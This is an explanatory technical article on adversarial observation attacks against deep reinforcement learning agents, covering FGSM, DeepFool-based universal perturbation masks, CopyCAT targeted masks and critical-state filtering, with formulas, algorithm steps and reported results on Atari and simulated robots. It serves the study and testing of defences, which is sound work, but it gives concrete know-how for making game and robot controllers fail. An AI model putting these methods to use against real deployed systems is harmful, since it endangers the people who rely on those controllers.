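# Defences against adversarial observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and how to test them with universal perturbations

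## Deep reinforcement learning agents and attacks on what they observe

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns how to act by trial and error. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and Go, and controllers for robots and cars. The trained program, or agent, receives observations, such as camera images, and chooses an action in response to each one. An attacker who can slightly alter those observations can often make the agent act badly without changing the game or the road itself. This is called an adversarial observation attack, and the agent under attack is called the victim.

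A developer can defend an agent by training it to tolerate altered observations, cleaning each observation before the agent uses it, watching for signs of tampering, or proving a lower bound on performance that holds for every alteration up to a stated size. How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Many attacks compute a new alteration for each observation, while others add one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, that the attacker has computed in advance. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang, Marchal and Asokan, 2021) argues that known defences lose much of their effect against such patterns.

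### The agent, its input and its score

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to its next state. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return. During training, most algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, but researchers usually test agents on the plain total.

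The running example is the Atari game Pong, a version of table tennis in which the agent moves a paddle against a computer opponent. The agent gains one point of reward for each rally it wins and loses one for each rally it loses. The game ends when one side has won 21 rallies, so the return ranges from −21 to 21. A well-trained agent wins every rally. The agent that Tekgul and Marchal attacked had a return of 21 in each of ten test episodes before they altered its input.

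Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the first networks to play Atari games from the screen alone, without access to the internal memory of the emulator that runs the game. Their agent received colour images of 210×160 pixels at 60 frames a second, which a preprocessing step turned into grey images of 84×84. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, and *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) notes that a network's image filters cannot detect velocity from one frame. The usual remedy is to stack the last four frames, which gives the network a short-term memory. The input is then 4×84×84, or 28,224 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

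Strictly, the state is the actual situation inside the game, but many papers also use the word for the stack of frames that the network takes as input. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) distinguishes observation from state. An observation is what the agent receives from outside, here a single frame, and the agent builds its state from several observations. This distinction matters when specifying what an attacker can access.

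### Value-based and policy-based agents

The agent of Mnih and colleagues, the deep Q-network or DQN, is value-based. Its network estimates a function Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The best possible Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action now to the value of the best action one step later:

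$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q^*(s_{t+1},a)\right]$$

Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to satisfying this equation. The trained agent computes a Q-value for each available action and takes the action with the largest. Nearly equal Q-values mean that the choice hardly matters at that moment.

Policy-based agents learn the action probabilities directly. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are the two that recur in this literature. Both train a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. They use this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. PPO also keeps each new version of the policy close to the last. Policy-based methods can handle continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, which DQN cannot because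 it needs a finite list of actions to compare.

An attacker therefore uses different information against the two families. Against DQN, the attacker can tell from the Q-values which action to suppress. Against an agent with continuous actions, the attacker may have only the critic to work with, and Tekgul and Marchal point out that an observation that lowers the critic's estimate need not change the policy's action.

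### What an observation attack may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the definition that most later work follows. An observation attack is a function ν that replaces the true state s by some nearby s′:

$$s'=\nu(s),\qquad \|s'-s\|\le\varepsilon$$

The agent chooses its action from π(· | s′), but the environment determines the next state and the reward from s, which in Pong is the clean stack of frames. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) still use the same model in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, and they point out that all the damage has to come through the agent's own bad choices. The definition excludes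 attacks on the environment, rewards, actions and the policy itself, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) list as further targets in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. What it permits depends on how one measures distance. For a perturbation δ = s′ − s with one entry per input number, the two common measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

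The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.01, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so under an ℓ2 limit the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. Shifting all 28,224 numbers by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.68, while turning two pixels from black to white gives only about 1.41.

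Budgets from different studies are hard to compare. The robot attacks in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) limit the change in raw sensor units, so ε has a different meaning in each environment. Budgets vary widely even among attacks on image-based agents. Tekgul and Marchal reduced undefended Pong agents to roughly the minimum score at ε = 0.01. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts using a learned model of its world. They used 24/255, or about 0.094, because much smaller budgets barely reduced its performance.

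### Computing a perturbation from the gradient

The simplest attack starts from a linear approximation. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a weighted sum of the pixels and may move each pixel by at most ε. The best plan is to move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each push is tiny, but the sum rises by ε times the total size of all the weights, and with 28,224 inputs that can be a lot. Deep networks are not linear, though they often behave almost linearly over surprisingly large regions. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore uses the gradient of a loss J in place of the weights:

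$$s'=s+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_s J(\theta,s)\right),\qquad J(\theta,s)=-\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights and a* the action the victim prefers on the clean input, which the attacker assumes is a good one. The gradient calculation holds a* fixed, and raising J makes that action less likely. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value instead of computing action probabilities, and the gradient of that hard choice is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore uses a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities, for the attack calculation only. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker omits the sign function and scales the gradient to the permitted length.

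Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step several times with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient and trimming the result back to the budget each time. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing attacks and defences, uses ten steps of ε/10 by default.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM, an attack from image classification, to game-playing agents. Mohan and colleagues credit them with the first systematic demonstration that these agents are vulnerable. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* was independent work from the same year. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, date a study of DQN by Behzadan and Munir before both.

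Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and two policy-based algorithms (TRPO and A3C, close relatives of PPO and A2C). They gave the attacker full access to the victim's network weights (white-box access) and averaged the return over ten episodes. Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable, and DQN was the most vulnerable algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Limiting the summed change instead favours large changes to a few pixels, and one such attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one.

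A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so converting the image back to ordinary 8-bit form removes it. An attacker who tampers with a camera feed or a screen could not deliver it; only someone who can write to the network's numerical input could. The result is therefore better evidence of how little perturbation the victims could tolerate than of what an outsider could have done to them.

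### What changes when the target is an agent

An agent's mistakes affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for continuous control, describes this difference, noting that a perturbation can change the agent's action, and through it the future states and the accumulated return. In Pong, a few wrong moves as the ball approaches can leave the paddle too far away for a later correct move to save the point, but a wrong move while the ball is travelling away often has no effect on the score.

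The fooling rate, the share of states in which a perturbation changes the agent's chosen action, can therefore mislead as a measure of harm. In Wang and colleagues' results on a simulated walking task, the attack that distorted the victim's action probabilities most, with a divergence of 1.35 from the clean ones, reduced the victim's return by 17%, but their own attack reduced it by 26% with a divergence of only 1.13. These are averages over five episodes, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the order of the results is reason enough to report the return as well.

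In principle, the attacker can plan ahead too. Once the victim has stopped learning, finding the most damaging ν is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's action is the choice of s′ and its reward is the victim's loss. FGSM targets only the victim's current action and doesn't account for later ones.

Standard FGSM perturbs all four frames of the stack together. In a running game, however, the agent has already stored three of those frames when the fourth arrives, so the attacker would have to rewrite them in the agent's memory. Hussenot and colleagues considered that too strong an assumption and altered only the newest frame. Tekgul and Marchal add that an attacker who can write to the agent's memory does not need subtle perturbations.

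An altered frame stays in the stack for several decisions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes preprocessing in which the agent decides once every four game frames and its input spans sixteen, so each observation feeds four consecutive decisions, over about a quarter of a second of play. A perturbation optimised for the newest position in the stack later moves into the three older ones, where its effect may be quite different. Agents with a longer memory can weaken an attack that treats every frame separately. DreamerV3 carries a running summary of everything it has observed, and Wang and colleagues found that frame-by-frame PGD reduced its return on the walking task by only 12.6%. Their own attack, which confined its changes to a small set of directions shared across frames, more than doubled that reduction. They attribute PGD's weaker effect to the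 running summary diluting isolated perturbations.

The attacker also has to act before the next frame arrives. At 60 frames a second, Pong leaves 16.7 milliseconds between frames, or about 16.3 after the DQN agent has done its own computing. Hussenot and colleagues wrote that computing a new attack at every step is generally not feasible in real time. That seems too pessimistic for FGSM, which Tekgul and Marchal measured at 1.3 milliseconds against the DQN agent and 2.1 against PPO and A2C agents, where the limit was 15.7. If each PGD step took as long as FGSM, ten steps would take about 13 milliseconds against DQN, just within the limit, and 21 against PPO, which is over it. Faster hardware would change these limits. The main obstacle for FGSM is the stored frames, which a universal perturbation avoids because the pattern is ready before each frame arrives.

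### Two meanings of "sanitised"

To compute their universal perturbations, Tekgul and Marchal first record the states that the victim passes through in one episode. They then "sanitize" this training set by keeping only the critical states, where the choice of action matters much, without changing their pixels. The attacker does this before the attack begins.

In computer security, sanitising an input more often means cleaning it, which is a defender's job. The defence sits between the attacker and the policy and processes every observation. Mohan and colleagues' library includes examples such as rounding each value to 4 bits, averaging the last three observations, and replacing a suspicious observation with the most recent clean one.

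From here on, **critical-state filtering** means the attacker's selection of training data, and **input sanitisation** means the defender's cleaning or replacement of observations. If a universal attack was trained on "sanitised" data, the attacker applied critical-state filtering to that data, but the victim may or may not use input sanitisation.

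## How a universal perturbation is computed and applied

The universal attack on game-playing agents comes from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would change a classifier's label on most photographs. For a classifier k̂, images x drawn from a distribution μ, a budget ε and a target fooling rate ρ, the pattern δ has to satisfy two conditions:

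$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\left(\hat k(x+\delta)\neq\hat k(x)\right)\ge\rho$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such a pattern for each of the six networks they tried, although it was not obvious that one would exist for a small ε. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 grey levels out of 255, patterns computed from 10,000 images changed the label on 78% to 94% of a separate set of 50,000. For one network, GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed the label on more than 30% of the separate set. Most of the changed images received one of a few "dominant" labels, which the researchers suspect occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

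Their algorithm builds the pattern image by image. Tekgul and Marchal kept its structure and replaced images with game states and labels with actions.

### From one recorded episode to a mask

The attacker watches the victim play one episode and stores every state. The attack is white-box, so the attacker also copies the victim's network and works on the copy, without disturbing the victim. For a DQN agent, the attacker copies the Q-network. For PPO and A2C agents, Tekgul and Marchal copy the critic and say that evaluating it for each action gives the missing Q-values. But the critic computes V(s), which does not take an action as input. The attacker could use the policy network's action probabilities instead.

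After critical-state filtering, which drops the states where the choice of action matters little, the attacker runs this loop:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next stored state s. If the copy already prefers a different action at s + δ than at s, skip this state.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δ that makes the preferred action at s + δ + Δ differ from the one at s.
4. Add Δ to δ and clip the result to the budget ε.
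5. After each pass through the stored states, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop at 95%, or after a set number of passes.

One pass is rarely enough, because clipping can undo a flip, and a change that flips the action in one state can restore it in another. The loop may never reach 95%, so it needs a limit on the number of passes. Any pattern it finds will be within the budget but may not be the smallest that works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got quite different patterns for the same network just by shuffling the images.

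The 95% applies to the recorded states, in which the victim is playing well. Once the attack takes effect, the victim starts to lose and reaches states it may never have visited in the recorded episode. Only a test in a running game can show whether the mask still works in those states.

### Finding the smallest change with DeepFool

Step 3 has no exact solution for a deep network, so the attacker approximates it with an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input x, which here is the stored state plus everything added so far. Let a* be the action that the copy prefers. For every other action a, the difference between the two gradients,

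$$w_a=\nabla_x Q(x,a)-\nabla_x Q(x,a^*),$$

is the direction in which a gains on a* fastest. DeepFool first picks the rival action that it can reach with the shortest step. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the rule for image classifiers, and with Q-values in place of class scores it becomes

$$\hat a=\arg\min_{a\neq a^*}\frac{Q(x,a^*)-Q(x,a)}{\|w_a\|_2}$$

The top of the fraction is the lead of a* over the rival, and the bottom is how fast a step in the best direction reduces that lead. Suppose one rival trails by 0.3 and its w has length 2, while another trails by only 0.2 but its w has length 0.5. The first is 0.15 away and the second 0.4, so DeepFool goes for the first, even though its Q-value is further behind. It then takes the step

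$$\Delta=\frac{Q(x,a^*)-Q(x,\hat a)}{\|w_{\hat a}\|_2^2}\;w_{\hat a}$$

If the network were linear, this step would make the two Q-values equal. Because it isn't, DeepFool recomputes the gradients and repeats the step until the action changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the method is optimal for a linear classifier with two classes, but that for a neural network it is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the smallest change. This matters little to the attacker, since a slightly larger change also flips the action.

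### Clipping to the budget

The line for step 4 in Tekgul and Marchal's algorithm contains an error. It reads

$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{sign}\left(\min\left(|\delta+\Delta|,\varepsilon\right)\right)$$

The absolute value removes the minus signs, and the sign function then turns every non-zero entry into 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is the full distance from black to white, or 100 times the budget when ε = 0.01. The correct version keeps the sign of each entry and limits its size:

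$$\delta_i\leftarrow\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i+\Delta_i)\cdot\min\left(|\delta_i+\Delta_i|,\varepsilon\right)$$

Clipping changes any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. This is the ℓ∞ case of the projection in the original method, which replaces a pattern that is too large with the nearest one inside the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole pattern to the permitted length. The masks that Tekgul and Marchal display for ε = 0.01 range from −0.01 to 0.01, so the mistake is probably in the printed line and not in the code that produced the results.

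### UAP-S and UAP-O

Tekgul and Marchal compute two kinds of mask. UAP-S, for "state-agnostic", is the same for every state but has a different pattern for each of the four frames in the stack. In Pong, each pattern is 84×84, so the mask has 28,224 numbers. UAP-O, for "observation-agnostic", uses one pattern for all four frames, so it has 7,056 numbers.

To get a shared pattern, UAP-O changes the DeepFool step. With N frames in the stack, and w_j standing for the part of w that belongs to frame j, every frame receives the average:

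$$\tilde\Delta=\frac{Q(x,a^*)-Q(x,\hat a)}{N\,\|w\|_2^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j$$

Where the frames' gradients disagree, they partly cancel, so the averaged step falls short of the point where the action flips and DeepFool has to take more steps. This may be one reason UAP-O took longer to compute than UAP-S on the Pong DQN agent, at 138 seconds against 36.

UAP-O can also be easier to deliver than UAP-S. In a running game, the attacker adds the pattern to each frame as it arrives, and the victim stores the altered frame. With UAP-S, each frame needs the pattern for its own position in the stack. This works if consecutive stacks share no frames, as with the victim Tekgul and Marchal describe, which builds a new state from the latest four observations after every fourth observation. If the stacks overlap, a stored frame moves into positions for which UAP-S has a different pattern, and the attacker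 must accept the mismatch or rewrite the victim's memory. UAP-O avoids this problem because its pattern is the same in every position.

### Averaged gradients: OSFW and OSFW(U)

A simpler way to get a reusable pattern is to average FGSM gradients over many states. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that consecutive game frames are so alike that a pattern computed from the first few should work on the rest. Their attack, which Tekgul and Marchal call OSFW, averages the gradients over the first k frames of an episode and adds the resulting pattern to every later frame.

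The best number of frames, k, depends on the game. Xiao and colleagues tested a variant that estimates gradients by querying the victim, and found that 10 frames were enough for a strong attack on Pong, while 160 worked better than 10 or 60 on the racing game Enduro. A fixed pattern of random noise was ineffective in their driving simulator, so the attack needs the gradient information.

OSFW has to compute a new pattern in every episode, while the game is already running. Tekgul and Marchal therefore made a precomputed version, OSFW(U), which takes the first k states from the recorded episode, without critical-state filtering, and uses the result in all later episodes. With the loss J from the FGSM formula, it is

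$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{s_i}J(\theta,s_i)\right)$$

The printed formula for J has Q in place of the action probability π. Q-values can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a DQN attacker needs the softmax here as well.

OSFW(U) computes every gradient at a clean state and takes a single step, which changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. UAP-S and UAP-O recompute the gradients as the mask grows and change many pixels by less than ε, so their masks are fainter for the same ε.

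Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, tested almost the same idea on the game Space Invaders. They averaged the gradient for the newest frame over one episode and added the resulting mask to every frame. ℓ∞ masks of up to three grey levels (about 0.012) were ineffective against DQN and its stronger successor Rainbow. Under an ℓ2 budget, however, a mask with the same Euclidean length as a shift of every pixel by one grey level reduced Rainbow to random play, and a mask about twice as long did the same to DQN.

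A likely explanation is that many pixels have gradients that change sign between states, so their average is close to zero. The sign function still moves those pixels by the full ε, while the ℓ2 version barely changes them. It is still unclear why the ℓ∞ version worked for Tekgul and Marchal. Tekgul and Marchal attacked different games and let the pattern vary across the stack, and Hussenot and colleagues made their game less predictable by having it sometimes repeat the agent's previous action.

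Two newer studies of robot controllers also average over recorded data, but take many small steps instead of one. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked robot-arm controllers trained on human demonstrations, without any reward. Their algorithm adds up the gradients over the whole dataset, moves every pixel of the mask a small step in the direction of the sum's sign, clips the mask to the range from −ε to ε, and repeats. The resulting masks cut average task success by at least 65% for every type of controller tested. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) uses the Adam optimiser to find one fixed mask for all images, by minimising an attack loss averaged over the training images. Neither method needs DeepFool or a list of possible actions, so both are easier to apply to continuous control.

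### CopyCAT: one mask for each action

All the masks so far are untargeted: they push the victim away from its preferred action, and it doesn't matter which action it takes instead. CopyCAT gives the attacker control over that choice. Hussenot and colleagues compute a separate mask δ_a for each action a, designed to make the victim take that action whatever is on the screen:

$$\max_{\delta_a}\;\mathbb{E}_{o_t\in\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi\left(a\mid f(o_t+\delta_a,\,o_{1:t-1})\right)-\alpha\|\delta_a\|_2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

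Here f is the frame-stacking function, 𝒟 is a set of 10,000 recorded observations, and α sets a penalty on the overall size of the mask. (The paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward larger masks.) During the game, the attacker runs a second policy of their choice on the screen and adds the mask for the action it selects to the incoming frame. This takes no gradient computation.

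Hussenot and colleagues call their setting read-only because the attacker can read the victim's weights but cannot write to its stored frames. The formula therefore adds δ_a only to the newest frame, o_t.

The CopyCAT experiments tested how much control this gives by using the masks to make a DQN agent imitate a higher-scoring Rainbow agent. A return as high as Rainbow's would show that the attacker was steering the whole course of play and not just disturbing single decisions. In Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, CopyCAT turned more than 99% of the victim's actions into the chosen ones, and the return reached Rainbow's. FGSM, aimed at the same actions and also limited to the newest frame, achieved at most about 75% in Space Invaders and did not match Rainbow's return in any of the three games. Even an 85% success rate was too low to make the victim's behaviour match Rainbow's.

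An attacker who wanted to do harm would choose a policy that plays to lose. But this much control over the agent needs a larger perturbation budget. CopyCAT worked consistently from about ε = 0.04, while Tekgul and Marchal's masks ruined most of their agents at 0.01.

### Results on undefended Atari agents

Tekgul and Marchal trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, then attacked all nine agents with perturbation budgets (ε) up to 0.01, averaging the return over ten episodes. Random noise did little damage. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every case once ε reached 0.004. At 0.01, all the attacks, universal or not, destroyed the agent's performance, except against the PPO agent on Freeway. UAP-O, OSFW and OSFW(U) were about equally effective overall, though OSFW's results varied more because its perturbation depended on how each episode began.

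The table gives their average returns for the two DQN agents at ε = 0.01, with the computing times for Pong.

| Attack | New pattern for | Time before the game | Time during the game | Return in Pong (21 without attack) | Return in Freeway (34 without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | each state | none | 1.3 ms | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| OSFW | each episode | none | 5.3 s | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| UAP-S | never | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 2.1 |
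| UAP-O | never | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | never | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 0.5 |

Tekgul and Marchal report that per-state FGSM was usually the strongest attack, with UAP-S second in almost every setup. The gap is clearest at small budgets, because by 0.01 most of the attacks already push the return close to its minimum.

For these two agents, OSFW(U) did at least as well as UAP-S with a fraction of the computation. Tekgul and Marchal still prefer UAP-S, arguing that averaged gradients work only because Atari episodes closely resemble each other. Their evidence is that OSFW(U) changed at most 30% of an image classifier's labels on photographs, compared with 78% for the original universal method. But the original method learned from 10,000 varied images, while UAP-S learns from a single episode of a predictable game, so the experiment doesn't show how well a UAP-S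 mask would carry over to an environment where episodes differ a lot.

### What the attacker gains from precomputing

Adding a finished mask takes about 0.027 milliseconds, and a new frame arrives about every 17 milliseconds. OSFW needs 5 to 7 seconds to compute its pattern. Unless the attacker can pause the game, they miss 102 states on average before the attack can start, according to Tekgul and Marchal. FGSM is about 50 to 80 times slower than adding a mask but still fits between two frames, so the mask's extra speed helps the attacker little in these games. It would matter more against a faster control loop or a larger network.

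The other advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to rewrite the victim's memory, as an attacker using standard FGSM must. FGSM's lead in the Atari results therefore depends on being able to rewrite memory, which the universal attacker doesn't need to do.

An attacker could also run FGSM on the newest frame alone, which requires no access to the memory either. Tekgul and Marchal did not include that attack in their comparison. In the Space Invaders experiments by Hussenot and colleagues, such per-frame attacks reduced both agents to random play with a budget of at most 0.2 grey levels, while constant masks needed one or two. The per-frame attacks were therefore much stronger with the same access to the victim. However, like the smallest perturbations of Huang and colleagues, a change of 0.2 grey levels would be lost in conversion to an 8-bit image.

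Precomputing also means that an attacker with an untargeted mask doesn't need to see the current frame at all.

### Robots and agents with memory

Tekgul and Marchal also attacked PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained to control two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These agents have no list of actions to flip, so the attacker tries to lower the critic's estimate instead. For each stored state, the loop looks for the smallest Δ that lowers the estimate by more than a margin α:

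$$V(s+\delta+\Delta)+\alpha<V(s)$$

The printed algorithm appears to contain another error here. It searches for a Δ only when the mask has already met this condition, but it should search when the mask has not met it.

The universal attack was weaker on these tasks. Over 50 episodes per setting, the attacks needed a budget ε of about 0.2 to be effective. FGSM did the most damage to Humanoid, while UAP-S overtook it on Walker2d from ε = 0.12. Tekgul and Marchal attribute the weakness to attacking indirectly through the critic. They suggest attacking a copy of the policy instead, but left that for later work. The victims also use only the current observation, so there is no stack of observations to rewrite, and UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack. FGSM took about 0.3 of the 7.9 milliseconds available, so the universal mask has little practical advantage here.

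In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tried the universal attack on DreamerV3, the agent that keeps a running summary of what it has observed. They compared six attacks, all with a budget of 24/255 and all starting 200 steps into a 1,000-step episode. On the simulated walking task, the universal mask lowered the return from 952 to 731, a loss of 23% and the second-largest of the six. On Pong it lowered the return only from 21 to 18, even though the budget was more than nine times the one that made the older Pong agents lose every rally. A per-frame attack by Zhang and colleagues lowered the Pong return to 7, and Wang and colleagues' own attack lowered it to 3. Wang and colleagues again averaged only five episodes and had an interest in their own method doing best, but the gap on Pong is large. They attribute the gap to the universal mask being static.

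## Filtering the attacker's training data to critical states

A mask can reach a high fooling rate without lowering the return if it changes actions only in states where the choice of action matters little. To avoid this, Tekgul and Marchal filter the recorded episode to critical states before computing UAP-S or UAP-O.

### The rule and a worked example

For each recorded state, the attacker turns the copied network's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and computes the variance of these probabilities across the actions. The state stays in the data set 𝒟 if its variance is at least the average for the whole episode:

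$$v(s)=\operatorname{Var}_{a\in\mathcal A}\left[\operatorname{softmax}\left(Q(s,a)\right)\right],\qquad \text{keep } s \text{ if } v(s)\ge\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal D}v(u)$$

Suppose the agent has three actions and the data set contains two states. In the first state, the Q-values are (2, 0, 0). Leaving discounting aside, this could be a moment in Pong when the first action wins the rally and the other two lose it. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, with a variance of about 0.103. In the second state, the Q-values are (0.1, 0, 0), the probabilities are about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and the variance is about 0.0003. The two variances average about 0.052, so the attacker keeps the first state and drops the second.

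Adding the same number to every Q-value doesn't change which states the filter keeps, so the selection depends only on differences between actions, not on whether the agent is winning or losing. Because the threshold is an average, at least one state always reaches it, and the filter keeps that state even if no decision in the episode matters. The share of states it keeps also varies. If 10 states in 100 had Q-values like (2, 0, 0) and the rest had values like (0.1, 0, 0), the attacker would keep 10, but would keep 90 if the proportions were reversed.

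### From choosing when to attack to choosing what to train on

The idea comes from the strategically timed attack that Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They argued that an attacker who perturbs every frame is more likely to be caught, and looked for a way to do the same damage with fewer perturbations. Finding the best steps to attack is impractical, because an episode of L steps allows 2^L choices and each one affects what the agent observes later. They therefore used a rule of thumb, attacking when the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities reaches a chosen threshold. The probabilities come from the policy network for A3C agents and from a softmax over the Q-values for DQN agents.

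At each chosen step, Lin and colleagues computed a new perturbation that pushed the agent towards its lowest-rated action. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, changed the action from up to down and the agent missed. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much, on average, as attacking all of them.

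Tekgul and Marchal use the critical states only to compute the mask, which their attacker then adds to every frame. They also replace the gap between probabilities with a variance, and the hand-picked threshold with the average. Xiao and colleagues had already used variance, in their case of the raw Q-values, to choose the frames from which to compute a universal perturbation.

A later measure of the same kind belongs to a defence. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, define the importance of a state as

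$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

and use it during training to penalise changes of action more heavily where they could cost more. When they ranked states from Pong by this weight, the ball was close to the agent's paddle in the highest-ranked state. Removing the weight made their agents less robust on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Weighting states by importance can therefore help a defender, but the experiment did not test whether it helps an attacker compute a mask.

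The three measures can disagree. The table adds a state in which two actions are equally good and one is very bad.

| Q-values | Variance used by Tekgul and Marchal | Probability gap used by Lin and colleagues | Importance weight used by Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.103 | 0.68 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.036 | 0.40 | 2 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

With all three states in the data set, the average variance is about 0.047, so the filter drops (2, 2, 0), even though its importance weight equals that of (2, 0, 0). This is probably right for an untargeted mask, which pushes the agent to whichever rival action is easiest to reach. In (2, 2, 0), that is likely to be the other good action. An attacker aiming at the worst action, as Lin and colleagues did, would want to keep the state.

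### Why such a mask might be hard to defend against

The filter is meant to focus the optimisation on decisions that affect the return. This makes sense because the DeepFool step has to be longer when the preferred action has a larger lead over its rivals. In the worked example the leads are 2 and 0.1, so with gradients of equal length the critical state needs a step 20 times as long. Without the filter, the attacker's loop can reach its 95% fooling rate mostly by flipping states that are easy to flip and hardly matter. If critical states made up less than 5% of the episode, the loop could stop without flipping any of them.

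Lin and colleagues found experimentally that harm is concentrated in a minority of steps. The claim that training on those steps gives a stronger universal mask rests only on argument, and the filter cannot guarantee it. In Pong, for example, the six standard actions include two commands for each paddle movement, because the fire button does nothing during a rally. Changing "up" to "up and fire" in a critical state therefore counts towards the fooling rate but does no harm.

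The results for the unfiltered OSFW(U) masks are evidence that the filter is not important. These masks roughly matched UAP-O on undefended Atari agents, and they did more damage than either filtered mask in every setting against one of the two existing defences that Tekgul and Marchal tested.

A constant mask soon occupies every frame the victim remembers, which may be a second difficulty for defenders. The mask's presence in those frames follows from how the attack works, but its effect on a defence has to be measured. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) provides some evidence. It uses universal masks as fingerprints, which the owner of an agent adds to a suspected copy's observations to check whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. Tekgul and Asokan then gave the stolen agent Visual Foresight, a defence that uses earlier frames to predict the current observation and acts on the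 prediction when it detects an attack. The stolen agent still made the original's mistakes. They attribute this to the earlier frames, which already contained the mask and could lead to a wrong prediction, but they did not test this explanation separately. Their masks came from randomly chosen states, so critical-state filtering played no part in the result.

The attack needs little computation during the game, which is also measured. This makes the attack easier to carry out but does not make a defence weaker. Schott and colleagues consider universal perturbations less effective than those computed for each observation.

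A defence can make the gradient at the current observation useless to an attacker without removing the nearby inputs that cause bad actions. FGSM would then fail, but a precomputed mask might still work because applying it requires no gradient. This is plausible but untested for the filter. Computing the mask does require gradients at the recorded states, so the defence could interfere at that stage, unless the attacker computed the mask on an undefended copy of the agent and it also worked on the defended one.

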